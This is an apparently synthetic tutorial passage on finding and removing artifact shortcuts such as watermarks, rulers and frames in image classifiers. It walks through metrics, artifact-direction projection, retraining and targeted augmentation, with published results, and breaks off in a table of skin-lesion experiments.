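# Removing known artifact shortcuts from image classifiers: augmentation, artifact compensation and retraining

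## What an artifact shortcut is and how a repair is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" and "car", or "benign" and "malignant". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples what the pictures of each class have in common. Sometimes the common feature is an accident of how people collected the pictures. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, a small line of text. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed that one classifier with excellent test scores identified horses mainly by that tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed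 the output from "car" to "horse".

The tag is an artifact, meaning a mark in an image or a trace of the imaging process that has no causal bearing on the label. Other examples are watermarks, stickers and a scanner's colour cast. A shortcut is a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. The core feature is the one that should decide the label, here the horse. An artifact in the data does not always become a shortcut. The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a neural network on the same photographs. It responded to the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when they removed the tag. Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do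 arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language.

### Layers, training and fine-tuning

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces the class scores. A layer's outputs for a given picture are called its activations. Deeper layers usually respond to larger and more abstract patterns, so an engineer looking for a watermark or a colour cast inside the network has to choose which layer to examine.

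The weights are the adjustable numbers that fix what each layer computes. Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), changes them step by step to lower the average loss over all $N$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the output for picture $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is larger the worse the output fits the label. Fine-tuning continues this process from weights that earlier training has already set, usually on a smaller or altered set of pictures, and sometimes holds some layers fixed. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names.

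### Why networks take up simple cues

The average loss does not distinguish between using a watermark and using the horse itself to classify an image. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons on images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller. It learned location, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the objects moved. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot show which of these rules a model has learned, because each of them would give the right answers.

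When several features predict the label, something about networks and their training determines which one they use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten zero or one to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half of the image was enough to predict the label. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs left it essentially unchanged. In their synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

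*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes a distinction that helps explain that last finding. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square. Each shape's colour carried information about the class, and its size set its availability. ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, relied on a larger circle even when the smaller square was more predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding nonlinear layers produced it, and more depth made it worse. A corner watermark is small, but it looks nearly the same in every picture, which presumably makes it far easier to extract than a horse whose pose varies.

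More data may or may not help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as choosing the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex rule that predicts better overtakes a simple one when $N$ exceeds the difference in $L$ divided by the difference in $D$. On coloured digits, networks did move from colour to digit shape as the training set grew, and the predicted and observed crossing points correlated at 0.976 across all their configurations. But the same logic can run the other way. When the images also carried small pixel patterns that were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the shape did, larger training sets moved the networks from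 the shape to the patterns. Collecting more pictures from the same source is therefore an unreliable repair. All of these experiments use constructed data with cleanly separable features, so they explain a tendency and cannot say how strong it will be for a given artifact in a given hospital's images.

### An example with four groups

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs in class A and 500 in class B, with a watermark on 2% of class A and 98% of class B. Examples that share a class and an artifact status form a group, so there are four groups. A model could use only the watermark, answering "B" when it is present and "A" when it is absent.

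| Group | Images | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without watermark | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| A, with watermark | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| B, without watermark | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| B, with watermark | 490 | 490 | 100% |

The model classifies 980 of 1,000 pictures correctly (98%) without having learned anything about either class. Ordinary training does little to change this, because the loss is averaged over all the pictures and relying on the watermark gives the wrong class for only 20 of them (2%).

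Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built datasets with these proportions and trained a ResNet-18 on each. In one dataset, the task was to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and every picture had a watermark whose opacity correlated with the label. The trained network scored 94.0% on validation pictures with the same imbalance, but 51.3% on a test set with equal groups and 7.3% in its worst group, which is close to the result of a rule that uses only the watermark. Checking accuracy on each group in the training data may not expose the problem either. On another dataset, where the shortcut was background brightness, the network classified every training group perfectly because it fitted the few contrary examples individually, but it learned nothing general from them and scored 1.8% in the worst test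 group.

### Measuring a repair

Average group accuracy is the plain mean of the group accuracies, $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g$, where $a_g$ is the accuracy within group $g$ and $G$ is the number of groups. It weights all groups equally, regardless of size. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest $a_g$. For the watermark rule, the average is 50% and the worst is 0%. Both are worth reporting because a repair can raise the mean while one group gets worse. Both are also unreliable when the rare groups have too few images, since one changed answer in a group of ten moves that group's accuracy by ten points. They cover only the artifacts that define the groups, so a model with good worst-group accuracy for watermarks may still rely on some other mark.

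An insertion test needs no rare groups. It adds the artifact to images that lack it and measures how far predictions change, as in the Ferrari picture. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, write it as

$$S=\frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-}\big\lVert f(h(x))-f(x)\big\rVert,$$

where $X^-$ is the set of images without the artifact and $h$ is the operation that adds it. One can also remove the artifact and measure the change, but an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels beneath it, so adding is usually easier. The test is only as good as $h$. A pasted watermark with unnatural edges may disturb a model for reasons that have nothing to do with the shortcut. A low $S$ is also compatible with a model that has stopped responding to the watermark and is still poor at recognising the classes, which is why group accuracies remain necessary.

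Plain accuracy can fall when a repair succeeds. Suppose a repaired model ignores the watermark and classifies 90% of each group correctly. Its worst-group accuracy has risen from 0% to 90%, but its accuracy on the original 1,000 pictures has dropped from 98% to 90%. Following the watermark every time gives the highest score on those pictures, even for a model that could combine both cues. If the model reads the core feature correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the watermark, only the watermark points to the right class in about 98 of the 1,000 pictures, and only the core feature does in about 18. Hermann and colleagues make the general point that some reliance on a shortcut is statistically optimal when it is correlated with the core feature, so they count as bias only the reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier. A drop in accuracy on data with the same artifact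 therefore doesn't prove that a repair has failed. It could also mean that the repair damaged the model's reading of the core feature, and the separate group accuracies distinguish these cases.

### Accidental artifacts and planted backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to training images, usually from several classes, and changes their labels to a target class, so that the trained model predicts that class whenever the trigger appears. An accidental artifact instead occurs in correctly labeled images, alongside the core feature.

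A defence that detects backdoors can miss accidental artifacts. Anders and colleagues put the same 3×3-pixel grey patch into two copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the copy with the accidental artifact, a quarter of the airplane pictures carried the patch. In the backdoored copy, 10% of all pictures carried it, and they relabelled those pictures "airplane". They then applied an existing backdoor defence, which ranks images by how far their activations lie from their class's average along the direction of greatest variation. The ranking separated the backdoored images perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.0, but for the accidental artifact the area was barely above 0.5, which is chance.

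A frog relabelled "airplane" is an outlier in its class because only the patch connects it to the label, whereas an airplane with a patch is still an airplane and does not stand out. Deleting outliers is therefore a reasonable defence against backdoors but should not be expected to find watermarks. The networks in this test had less than 50% accuracy on clean validation images, so the exact gap might differ for better networks, but the explanation does not depend on their quality.

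### How people find artifacts

The usual starting point is an attribution map, a picture of how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score backwards through the layers according to each unit's contribution. Every pixel ends up with a share of the score, and the shares add up to the original score. For the tagged horse pictures, the largest shares were on the tag in the lower left corner.

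One map describes one prediction, and an artifact may appear in only a small part of a class. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore computes maps for all the pictures of a class and clusters them by similarity, so that a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of maps. For the Fisher vector model's horse class, SpRAy produced four clusters: horse and rider, the tag in portrait-format pictures, the tag in landscape-format pictures, and hurdles with other riding scenery. It also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The padding that made aeroplane photographs square was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

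For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Anders and colleagues added a score for how sharply each class's clusters separate, so that people know which classes to inspect first. A high score was a good indicator of an artifact, but some classes with very low scores had one too. Even in a high-scoring class, a person still has to judge which clusters reflect an artifact. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct clusters showed valid swimming trunks, and only the next one, full of bare male torsos, suggested a shortcut. The clusters can also supply the group labels that many repairs need, but these labels contain errors, especially when the rare groups are tiny.

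### Where a repair can act

Once the artifact is known, the most direct intervention is to edit the images. One can crop out the artifact, paint over it, or paste it into pictures of every class so that it no longer predicts the label. Resampling instead changes how often training uses each picture, for instance by drawing equally from all four groups or by dropping every picture with the artifact. Dropping pictures is simple, but as Anders and colleagues point out, it discards their useful content, a serious loss when data are scarce.

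A repair can also change the loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-performing group, while other methods keep the average and add a penalty when the model's output is sensitive to the artifact. This penalty often uses the artifact direction, also called a concept activation vector (CAV), which is the direction in a layer's activations that separates images with the artifact from images without it. An engineer can also change the activations themselves by inserting a step into the network that gives every image the same value along that direction. Artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of repairs that add, project out or penalise the artifact direction.

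Finally, some repairs change only some of a trained network's weights. Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits the final layer on equal numbers of images from each group, on the assumption that the earlier layers already extract the core feature but the final layer gives it too little weight. Other methods edit the weights that encode a particular rule, or prune the units that respond to the artifact.

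## Watermarks in ImageNet: adding or projecting out the artifact direction

A network that relies on a watermark has to represent it in its activations. If that representation is a single direction in one layer, an engineer can strengthen or weaken it for any image by moving the image's activations along that direction. Anders and colleagues built artifact compensation on the assumption that such a direction exists. Their augmentative version adds the artifact to images of every class and retrains part of the network, while their projective version removes it from every image and needs no retraining. They tested both on artifacts they had found in ImageNet.

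### A decision boundary tilted by an artifact

The simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier that computes the score $w^\top x+b$ for a point $x$ and converts that score into a probability. The decision boundary is where the score is zero. Suppose each image is a point in a plane. Its height is the value of the core feature, which separates class A from class B, and its horizontal position is the strength of an artifact. When no image has the artifact, training produces a horizontal boundary midway between the classes.

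Anders and colleagues then shifted some of the class A points far to the right, as if those images had a watermark, and trained again. The boundary tilted but still classified every training point correctly, so the problem was not visible in the training accuracy. The boundary tilts because the loss keeps falling as correct scores become more confident, and putting some weight on the artifact makes the scores of the watermarked class A images more confident. After training, the model misclassifies any class B image whose watermark moves its point to the class A side of the tilted boundary.

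To repair the classifier, they computed the average shift that the artifact causes within class A,

$$v=\frac{1}{|X_A^+|}\sum_{x\in X_A^+}x-\frac{1}{|X_A^-|}\sum_{x\in X_A^-}x,$$

where $X_A^+$ contains the class A images with the artifact (artifact label 1) and $X_A^-$ contains those without it (artifact label 0). They added $v$ to some of the class B points and continued training. The boundary returned almost to its original position, because lying far to the right no longer pointed to class A.

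### Fitting the direction and moving along it

In a neural network, $x$ is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, usually with thousands of entries. Here Anders and colleagues estimated the artifact direction $v$ differently, by training a linear support vector machine (SVM) to tell artifact images from clean ones. A linear SVM separates two sets of points by a flat boundary with as wide a margin as possible, and $v$ is the vector of length 1 at right angles to that boundary. Both sets of images should come from the same class. Otherwise, as Delzer and Bender explain, the correlation between the artifact and the label mixes the core feature into $v$.

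Both versions of the repair then apply the same map,

$$h(x)=(I-vv^\top)x+vv^\top z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is a fixed reference point. The number $v^\top x$ measures how far $x$ lies along the artifact direction. The first term removes that component from $x$, and the second puts the component of $z$ in its place. Every direction at right angles to $v$ keeps its value. *From Hope to Safety* (2023), which introduced a version that penalises the direction during training, writes the same map as $x+\gamma(x)v$. The step $\gamma(x)$ is whatever brings the image to the reference level, so it equals $v^\top(z-x)$.

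In the projective form, $z$ is the mean activation of clean images, and the map becomes a permanent extra layer in the network. For example, if $v=(1,0)$ and $z=(0.2,0)$, and a class B image with the artifact has activation $x=(3,-1)$, the map replaces the first coordinate and gives $(0.2,-1)$. If the classifier's weights are $(0.8,1)$ and positive scores mean class A, the score falls from $0.8\cdot 3-1=1.4$ to $0.8\cdot 0.2-1=-0.84$, which corrects the prediction from A to B. For a class A image with the artifact at $(3,1)$, the score falls from 3.4 to 1.16, and the prediction remains A.

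In the augmentative form, $z$ is the mean activation of artifact images. If that mean is $(3,0)$, the map moves a clean class B image from $(0.2,-1)$ to $(3,-1)$, where the old weights give a score of 1.4 and the wrong class. The augmentative form is therefore useless without retraining, which can reduce the loss from these new errors by lowering the 0.8 weight on the artifact direction. Anders and colleagues apply the map to a random share of the images during fine-tuning, so that every class appears both with and without the artifact. They train only the layers after the map, because the direction would no longer represent the artifact if the earlier layers changed.

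For logistic regression, projection is equivalent to replacing the weights and the constant:

$$w'=(I-vv^\top)w,\qquad b'=b+(w^\top v)(v^\top z).$$

In the example, $w'=(0,1)$ and $b'=0.16$. The reference point affects only the constant, so it shifts the boundary without changing its slope. With the clean mean as $z$, the scores of clean images barely change, but in the two-class picture the boundary ends up somewhat too close to class A. Using the mean of all class A images, with and without the artifact, moves the boundary back towards the middle but also changes the scores of clean images.

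If a watermark always looks the same, one can paste it into the pixels without using an activation direction. Anders and colleagues did this with $h(x)=(I-\mathrm{diag}(\alpha))x+\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)z$, where $\alpha$ holds the watermark's opacity at each pixel and $z$ holds its colours. Where $\alpha$ is zero, the photograph $x$ doesn't change.

### Retraining with the artifact in every class

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, each with colour added to 20% of the images of a different digit. All the networks scored about 99% on test images with the same proportion of colour. When every test image was coloured, some networks lost little accuracy, but others fell to about 10%, the score for naming the same digit every time. After further training with colour on 20% of the images of every digit, all the networks did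 nearly as well on fully coloured test images as on the ordinary ones.

ImageNet is a harder case because the artifacts are real and nobody knows in advance how much a network relies on them. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) on 100 of the classes. For each artifact, they used the same settings to train one copy on images with the artifact pasted in across classes and a control copy on unmodified images. They then measured accuracy on the original validation images and again with the artifact pasted into all of them.

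The repair clearly helped with two artifacts. Many photographs in the "carton" class have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, and the repaired copy was clearly more accurate than the control when every validation image had those characters. Many pictures in the "jigsaw puzzle" class are ordinary photographs with a cutting pattern on top. When every validation image had the pattern, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired copy's returned to about 50%. Neither repair visibly reduced accuracy on the original images. However, the jigsaw result is difficult to interpret because, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge, the pattern is the only class-defining feature in many of these pictures, so a photograph of a panda with the pattern over it could reasonably count as a picture of a jigsaw puzzle.

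The repair made little difference for the other artifacts. Removing reliance on mannequin heads in the "stole" class (a kind of shawl) gave a slight gain. A small watermark in the corner of carton pictures and rounded picture corners in the stole class had hardly any effect on either copy. The corner watermark occurs in many ImageNet classes, which makes it a poor clue to any one of them, and random cropping during training may often have cut it off.

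The most surprising case was the watermark in the lower left corner of garbage truck pictures. It had high relevance in the attribution maps, and the repair consistently reduced that relevance. But pasting the watermark into every validation image hardly lowered the control's accuracy, so there was almost no lost accuracy to recover. A mark can receive much of the relevance in an attribution map without changing many predictions, which is a good reason to run an insertion test before starting a repair.

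Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, tested the carton watermark separately. They built a five-way task from "carton" and the classes that VGG-16 tends to confuse with it: "crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe". Pasting Chinese characters into 25% of the pictures that did not show cartons lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Their repair splits a layer's activations into four subspaces, each a set of directions that matters for the "carton" score, and one of these responded to the watermark. Subtracting that subspace's above-average contribution from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points without any retraining or artifact labels. Retraining only the network's last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8. These results support the view that the network uses the watermark, but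 accuracy fell by only about six points, even on a task that the researchers had chosen to expose the problem.

Anders and colleagues also ran the augmentative repair inside the network, using the SVM direction. They compared repairs at the pixels (layer 0) with repairs at layers 4 and 10 of VGG-16's feature extractor, which comes before the final classifying layers. During fine-tuning, they mixed the direction into the activations half of the time. The repaired networks were as accurate as the controls on unmodified validation images and far more accurate than the controls when the direction was added to every image. At the best layer, the repaired network was nearly as accurate with the direction added as on unmodified images.

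The repair worked best on the pixels for the jigsaw pattern, which looks much the same in every picture, and at layer 10 for mannequin heads, which vary in position and pose. This fits the tendency of deeper layers to respond to an object wherever it appears. These measurements are less reliable than those from pasted watermarks because the researchers used the same estimated direction $v$ for the repair and the test. A network that has learned to ignore $v$ will pass such a test even if $v$ represents something other than the artifact.

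### Projection on digits, photographs, skin lesions and faces

Fine-tuning is slow, and an engineer who finds artifacts one at a time would have to repeat it for each. Projection needs no fine-tuning. Anders and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, inserting the projection at the input or after the first layer and colouring half or all of the test images. The projected network was more accurate than the original on these images, although its accuracy still declined slightly as the share of coloured images grew. Results varied widely, perhaps because the researchers had fitted each direction on one digit and applied it to all ten. When they replaced $v$ with a random direction, accuracy fell well below that of the original network, so the benefit depended on the fitted direction.

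Natural artifacts, such as a mannequin's head, are harder to insert into thousands of photographs, so the researchers instead added $v$ to the activations and checked whether projecting it out restored the scores. They did this for ImageNet, ISIC 2019 (skin lesion photographs) and Adience (face photographs labelled male or female).

| Dataset, artifact and layer | Average score for | Unmodified | $v$ added | $v$ added, then projected |
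|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mannequin head, layer 4 | the image's true class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | "stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ISIC 2019, coloured patch, layer 4 | the image's true class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| | "melanocytic nevus" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| ISIC 2019, coloured patch, layer 0 | the image's true class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| | "melanocytic nevus" | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
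| Adience, shirt collar, layer 10 | "female" | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| | "male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The ImageNet figures are class scores, scaled so that the largest in each image has size 1. The other figures are probabilities. The scores for the true class and the artifact's class can overlap, so they may add up to more than 1.

Most of the scores returned nearly to their original values, but this test can hardly fail. Because $v$ has length 1, $(I-vv^\top)v=0$, and therefore

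$$h(x+cv)=h(x)$$

for any number $c$. Projection cancels whatever one adds along $v$, regardless of what $v$ represents. The skin lesion results at layer 0 illustrate this. Coloured patches occur only in the class "melanocytic nevus", a benign mole, so adding a true patch direction should raise that class's probability. At layer 0 it fell to zero instead, which means that the direction did not represent patches. Projection still restored most of the scores. The more informative columns are the ones for unmodified images and for $v$ added, since they show whether the direction pushes the network towards the artifact's class. At layer 10 for skin lesions it did so strongly, lowering the probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raising that of "melanocytic nevus" from 0.51 to 0.94.

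A network that treats the patches as a sign of a benign mole could miss a cancer, but the figures do not measure clinical benefit. VGG-16 reached 82.15% accuracy on held-out lesion images, but Anders and colleagues computed the probabilities in the table on the whole training set because the official test images had no public labels. They did not report accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, where the shortcut would do harm.

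To test whether projection removed real artifacts, they compared attribution maps of unmodified pictures before and after the repair. For skin lesions, relevance moved from the patches to the moles at layer 10, but at layer 4 the mole itself sometimes lost relevance. On ImageNet, the outline of a laptop lid found in many "laptop" pictures lost relevance at layer 4, while at layer 10 the projection also suppressed parts of the picture printed on the lid. But for bare torsos in the "swimming trunks" class, the effect was diffuse at layer 4 and precise at layer 10, where the trunks gained relevance. These maps are better evidence than the restored scores because the artifacts are real, but the researchers showed only about three pictures per artifact, and readers have to judge the maps by eye.

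Projection overcorrected on Adience, where the artifact is less well defined. Shirt collars are common in the male class and rare in the female class, and VGG-16, which classified 94.02% of test images correctly, used them as a sign of "male". The researchers fitted the direction on male faces with and without collars. Projecting it out left "male" at 0.40 instead of 0.51. One possible reason, based on attribution maps, is that the direction had partly captured uncovered ears, which often appear with collars in these photographs.

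The direction was fitted without any female faces and worked less well on them. Collars did not reliably lose relevance, and the projection sometimes treated long hair or a pearl necklace as a collar. At layer 10, it corrected 8.4% of the errors on male faces and 3.1% of those on female faces, but it introduced errors in 0.4% of the male faces and 0.9% of the female faces that the network had previously classified correctly. Because the network was already right about 94% of the time, the new errors outnumbered the corrections and overall accuracy fell. Accuracy can drop after a successful repair if the test images contain the same artifact, but the mistakes with hair and necklaces suggest that part of this drop came from removing information unrelated to collars.

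### When the estimated direction is wrong

The worst failure in the ImageNet experiments was with ocarinas, small wind instruments that often have a colourful pattern. The repair seemed to succeed in the insertion test, where the fine-tuned network was much less sensitive to $v$ than the control. However, the coloured pattern kept much of its relevance in the attribution maps. Anders and colleagues suggest that the pattern varied too much between pictures, or that their examples did not define it precisely enough, so the network became insensitive to a direction that missed part of the pattern.

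The SVM may be part of the problem. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a linear classifier's weights are fitted to separate two sets of images, and the weights that do this best need not point in the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. Suppose an artifact shifts activations by $(1,0)$. Unrelated differences between images, such as lighting, scatter them with variance 0.5 in all directions and an additional variance of 1 along the diagonal $(1,1)$. The artifact doesn't change the second coordinate, but that coordinate helps to estimate how much of the first is due to these differences, so a good classifier subtracts some of the second from the first. The formula that Pahde and colleagues derive gives weights proportional to $(1,-0.5)$, about 27 degrees away from the true direction.

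That error makes projection much less effective. With the weights $(0.8,1)$ from the earlier example, the artifact adds 0.8 to the score. Projecting out $(1,0)$ would reduce this to zero. Projecting out $(1,-0.5)$, scaled to length 1, turns the artifact's shift into $(0.2,0.4)$, which still adds 0.56. This removes only 30% of the artifact's effect, even though the classifier that gave this direction separates artifact images from clean ones better than the true direction would.

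Pahde and colleagues propose to reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the artifact label $t$ from the activations $a$, they predict the activations from the label, which gives

$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[a,t]}{\sigma_t^2}=\bar a^+-\bar a^-,$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the label and $\bar a^+$ and $\bar a^-$ are the mean activations with and without the artifact. For a yes-or-no label, this is simply the difference of the two means, the same vector that Anders and colleagues used in their logistic-regression picture. Noise that is unrelated to the artifact averages out. The vector also follows changes of scale correctly. If someone multiplies one activation by 1,000, the artifact's shift in that activation grows by the same factor, and so does the difference of means, while the weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by that factor.

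To test this, they needed to know the true direction, so they added timestamps to skin lesion images, brightened hand radiographs and rendered artificial birds with exchangeable parts. They could then compare the activations of the same image with and without the feature. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were. The SVM was better at separating the two sets of images, which is what it is trained to do. Rescaling the activations improved the SVM direction, but it was still less accurate than the difference of means.

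A better artifact direction can still reduce accuracy on clean images more. When Pahde and colleagues used the directions in the training penalty on ResNet-18, accuracy on lesion images that all had a timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with the difference of means and to 59% with the SVM direction. Accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the difference of means and to 82% with the SVM direction. A repair that removes more of the artifact may also remove more of what the network uses to classify the lesion.

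The difference of means does not separate features that always occur together. In the "stole" class, every picture with rounded corners showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, so no method can separate the corners from the stole using those pictures alone. Anders and colleagues found that projection at layer 4 reduced the relevance of the corners, whereas at layer 10 it mainly reduced that of the blue stole. Ears and collars in Adience pose a milder form of the same problem. In such cases, the engineer needs other pictures or has to create pairs that differ only in the artifact.

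Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that the accuracy of the classifier used to find $v$ does not reveal such errors. They trained linear classifiers, or probes, to detect 148 kinds of object in the activations of ResNet-50, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. For each object, they also trained a second probe whose "positive" examples were images without the object that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing it. Because none of its training images contained the object, the second probe could learn only the features that tend to accompany it. It still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

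The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. A watermark with a fixed appearance is probably easier to isolate than a sink in a bathroom, so the error may be smaller for many artifacts. Still, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that $v$ represents the intended artifact. Attribution maps for the probe, which Anders and colleagues also computed, are a more direct check, and inserting the real artifact into the pixels is better still where possible.

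### Suppression without unlearning

Projecting out the artifact direction leaves the rest of the network unchanged, even if the direction is perfect. Anders and colleagues therefore distinguish projection, which suppresses an artifact, from unlearning, which changes the network's weights. In the two-coordinate example, projection reduces the weight on the artifact from 0.8 to 0 and leaves the weight on the core feature at 1. If the network learned the core feature poorly because it could classify many training images by the artifact alone, projection does not correct this. The earlier layers still compute the artifact, and any trace of it outside $v$ reaches the later layers.

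Anders and colleagues conclude that projection will not improve generalisation and is mainly useful for estimating more fairly how well a network does without the artifact. The first claim seems too strong, since in their own picture projection corrects the classification of a class B image that has the watermark. But projection only fixes errors that the artifact causes directly, and it does not improve the network's recognition of the core feature.

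Whether projection helps without further training depends on where the artifact occurs. Delzer and Bender explain that the original method assumes the artifact appears in only one class. The network has then been trained on clean images of every class, and the tilted boundary classifies them correctly, so it is safe to make all images look clean. The earlier four-group example, where almost every class B image had a watermark, breaks this assumption. If projection makes every image look unwatermarked, a network that relies only on the watermark will classify them all as A. It then gets all of class A right and all of class B wrong, so neither average group accuracy nor worst-group accuracy improves.

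In such cases one has to fine-tune the network after inserting the projection. Every image now has the same value along the artifact direction, so the later layers can lower the loss only by using other features, including the core feature. Delzer and Bender warn that the layers before the projection must stay frozen during this training. Otherwise the network may learn to encode the watermark in a direction that the projection does not remove.

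Projection also acts on images that never had the artifact. It leaves them nearly unchanged only if clean images vary little along $v$ and the core features lie at right angles to it. Delzer and Bender consider this doubtful for small datasets and for layers in which features overlap, and finding a suitable layer may take a lot of tuning. Applying a single projection to every class is a further problem in networks with many classes. Removing the direction for overlaid text might improve recognition of cartons but worsen recognition of comic books, for which text is a legitimate clue. Later variants of artifact compensation address this by applying the correction only under certain conditions.

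## Rulers, hair and stickers in skin lesion photographs: pasting in and painting out

Editing the photographs themselves works with any kind of classifier and does not require estimating an artifact direction. However, it is hard to paste in an artifact convincingly or to erase one without leaving a trace. Much of the evidence comes from dermoscopic images, close-ups of skin lesions taken through a magnifying device called a dermatoscope. These images often contain rulers, hair, gel bubbles, ink or coloured stickers, and the device's round lens can leave a black frame around the picture.

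### Equal rates or no artifact at all

Pasting an artifact into images of all classes and painting it out of every image both aim to make it equally common in every class. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, compiled annotations for about 4,000 skin lesion images. Black frames appeared in 5.2% of the benign images and 26.1% of the malignant ones. Hair appeared in 47.9% of the benign images and 43.4% of the malignant ones, so hair alone is a weak predictor of the label.

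If $a_c$ is the artifact's original rate in class $c$, and one pastes it into every image with probability $p$, the new rate is

$$a_c'=1-(1-a_c)(1-p).$$

With $p=0.5$, frames would appear in 52.6% of benign images and 63.0% of malignant ones. This would make them 1.2 times as common in malignant images as in benign ones, down from five times. The absence of a frame would be as informative as before, because both classes would lose the same share of their frameless images.

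Pasting frames into 22% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones would make the rates exactly equal. But if the pasted frames look different from real ones, the network can learn that a pasted frame means "benign". Using the same $p$ for both classes avoids this but leaves some of the original correlation in place.

Like an opaque watermark, a ruler is easier to add than to remove. An engineer can add rulers using only some cut-outs, but removing them requires finding every ruler in the dataset, outlining it completely and filling in the hidden skin with invented detail, a step called inpainting. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues warned in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) that removing hair or camera reflections, even with advanced inpainting, can leave part of the bias behind or create new artifacts.

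### Pasting frames and rulers into every class

The researchers call their version of pasting in "targeted data augmentation". They tested it on ISIC 2020, which contains 33,126 dermoscopic images, with three networks. DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 are convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The Vision Transformer (ViT) divides an image into squares and relates every square to every other. During training, the researchers pasted in either frames or rulers with probability $p$, rotating and scaling them at random. They used six frames for training and five others for testing, so that a network could not do well in testing by memorising the training frames. They took the rulers from 411 outlined examples.

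They then ran an insertion test on all the test images and counted how many predictions flipped between benign and malignant. The F1 score in the table is for unmodified test images, and it falls when a network misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Network and artifact | Flipped, no pasting in training | Flipped, $p=0.5$ | F1, no pasting | F1, $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frame | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
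| EfficientNet-B2, frame | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
| ViT, frame | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| DenseNet121, ruler | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2, ruler | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| ViT, ruler | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |

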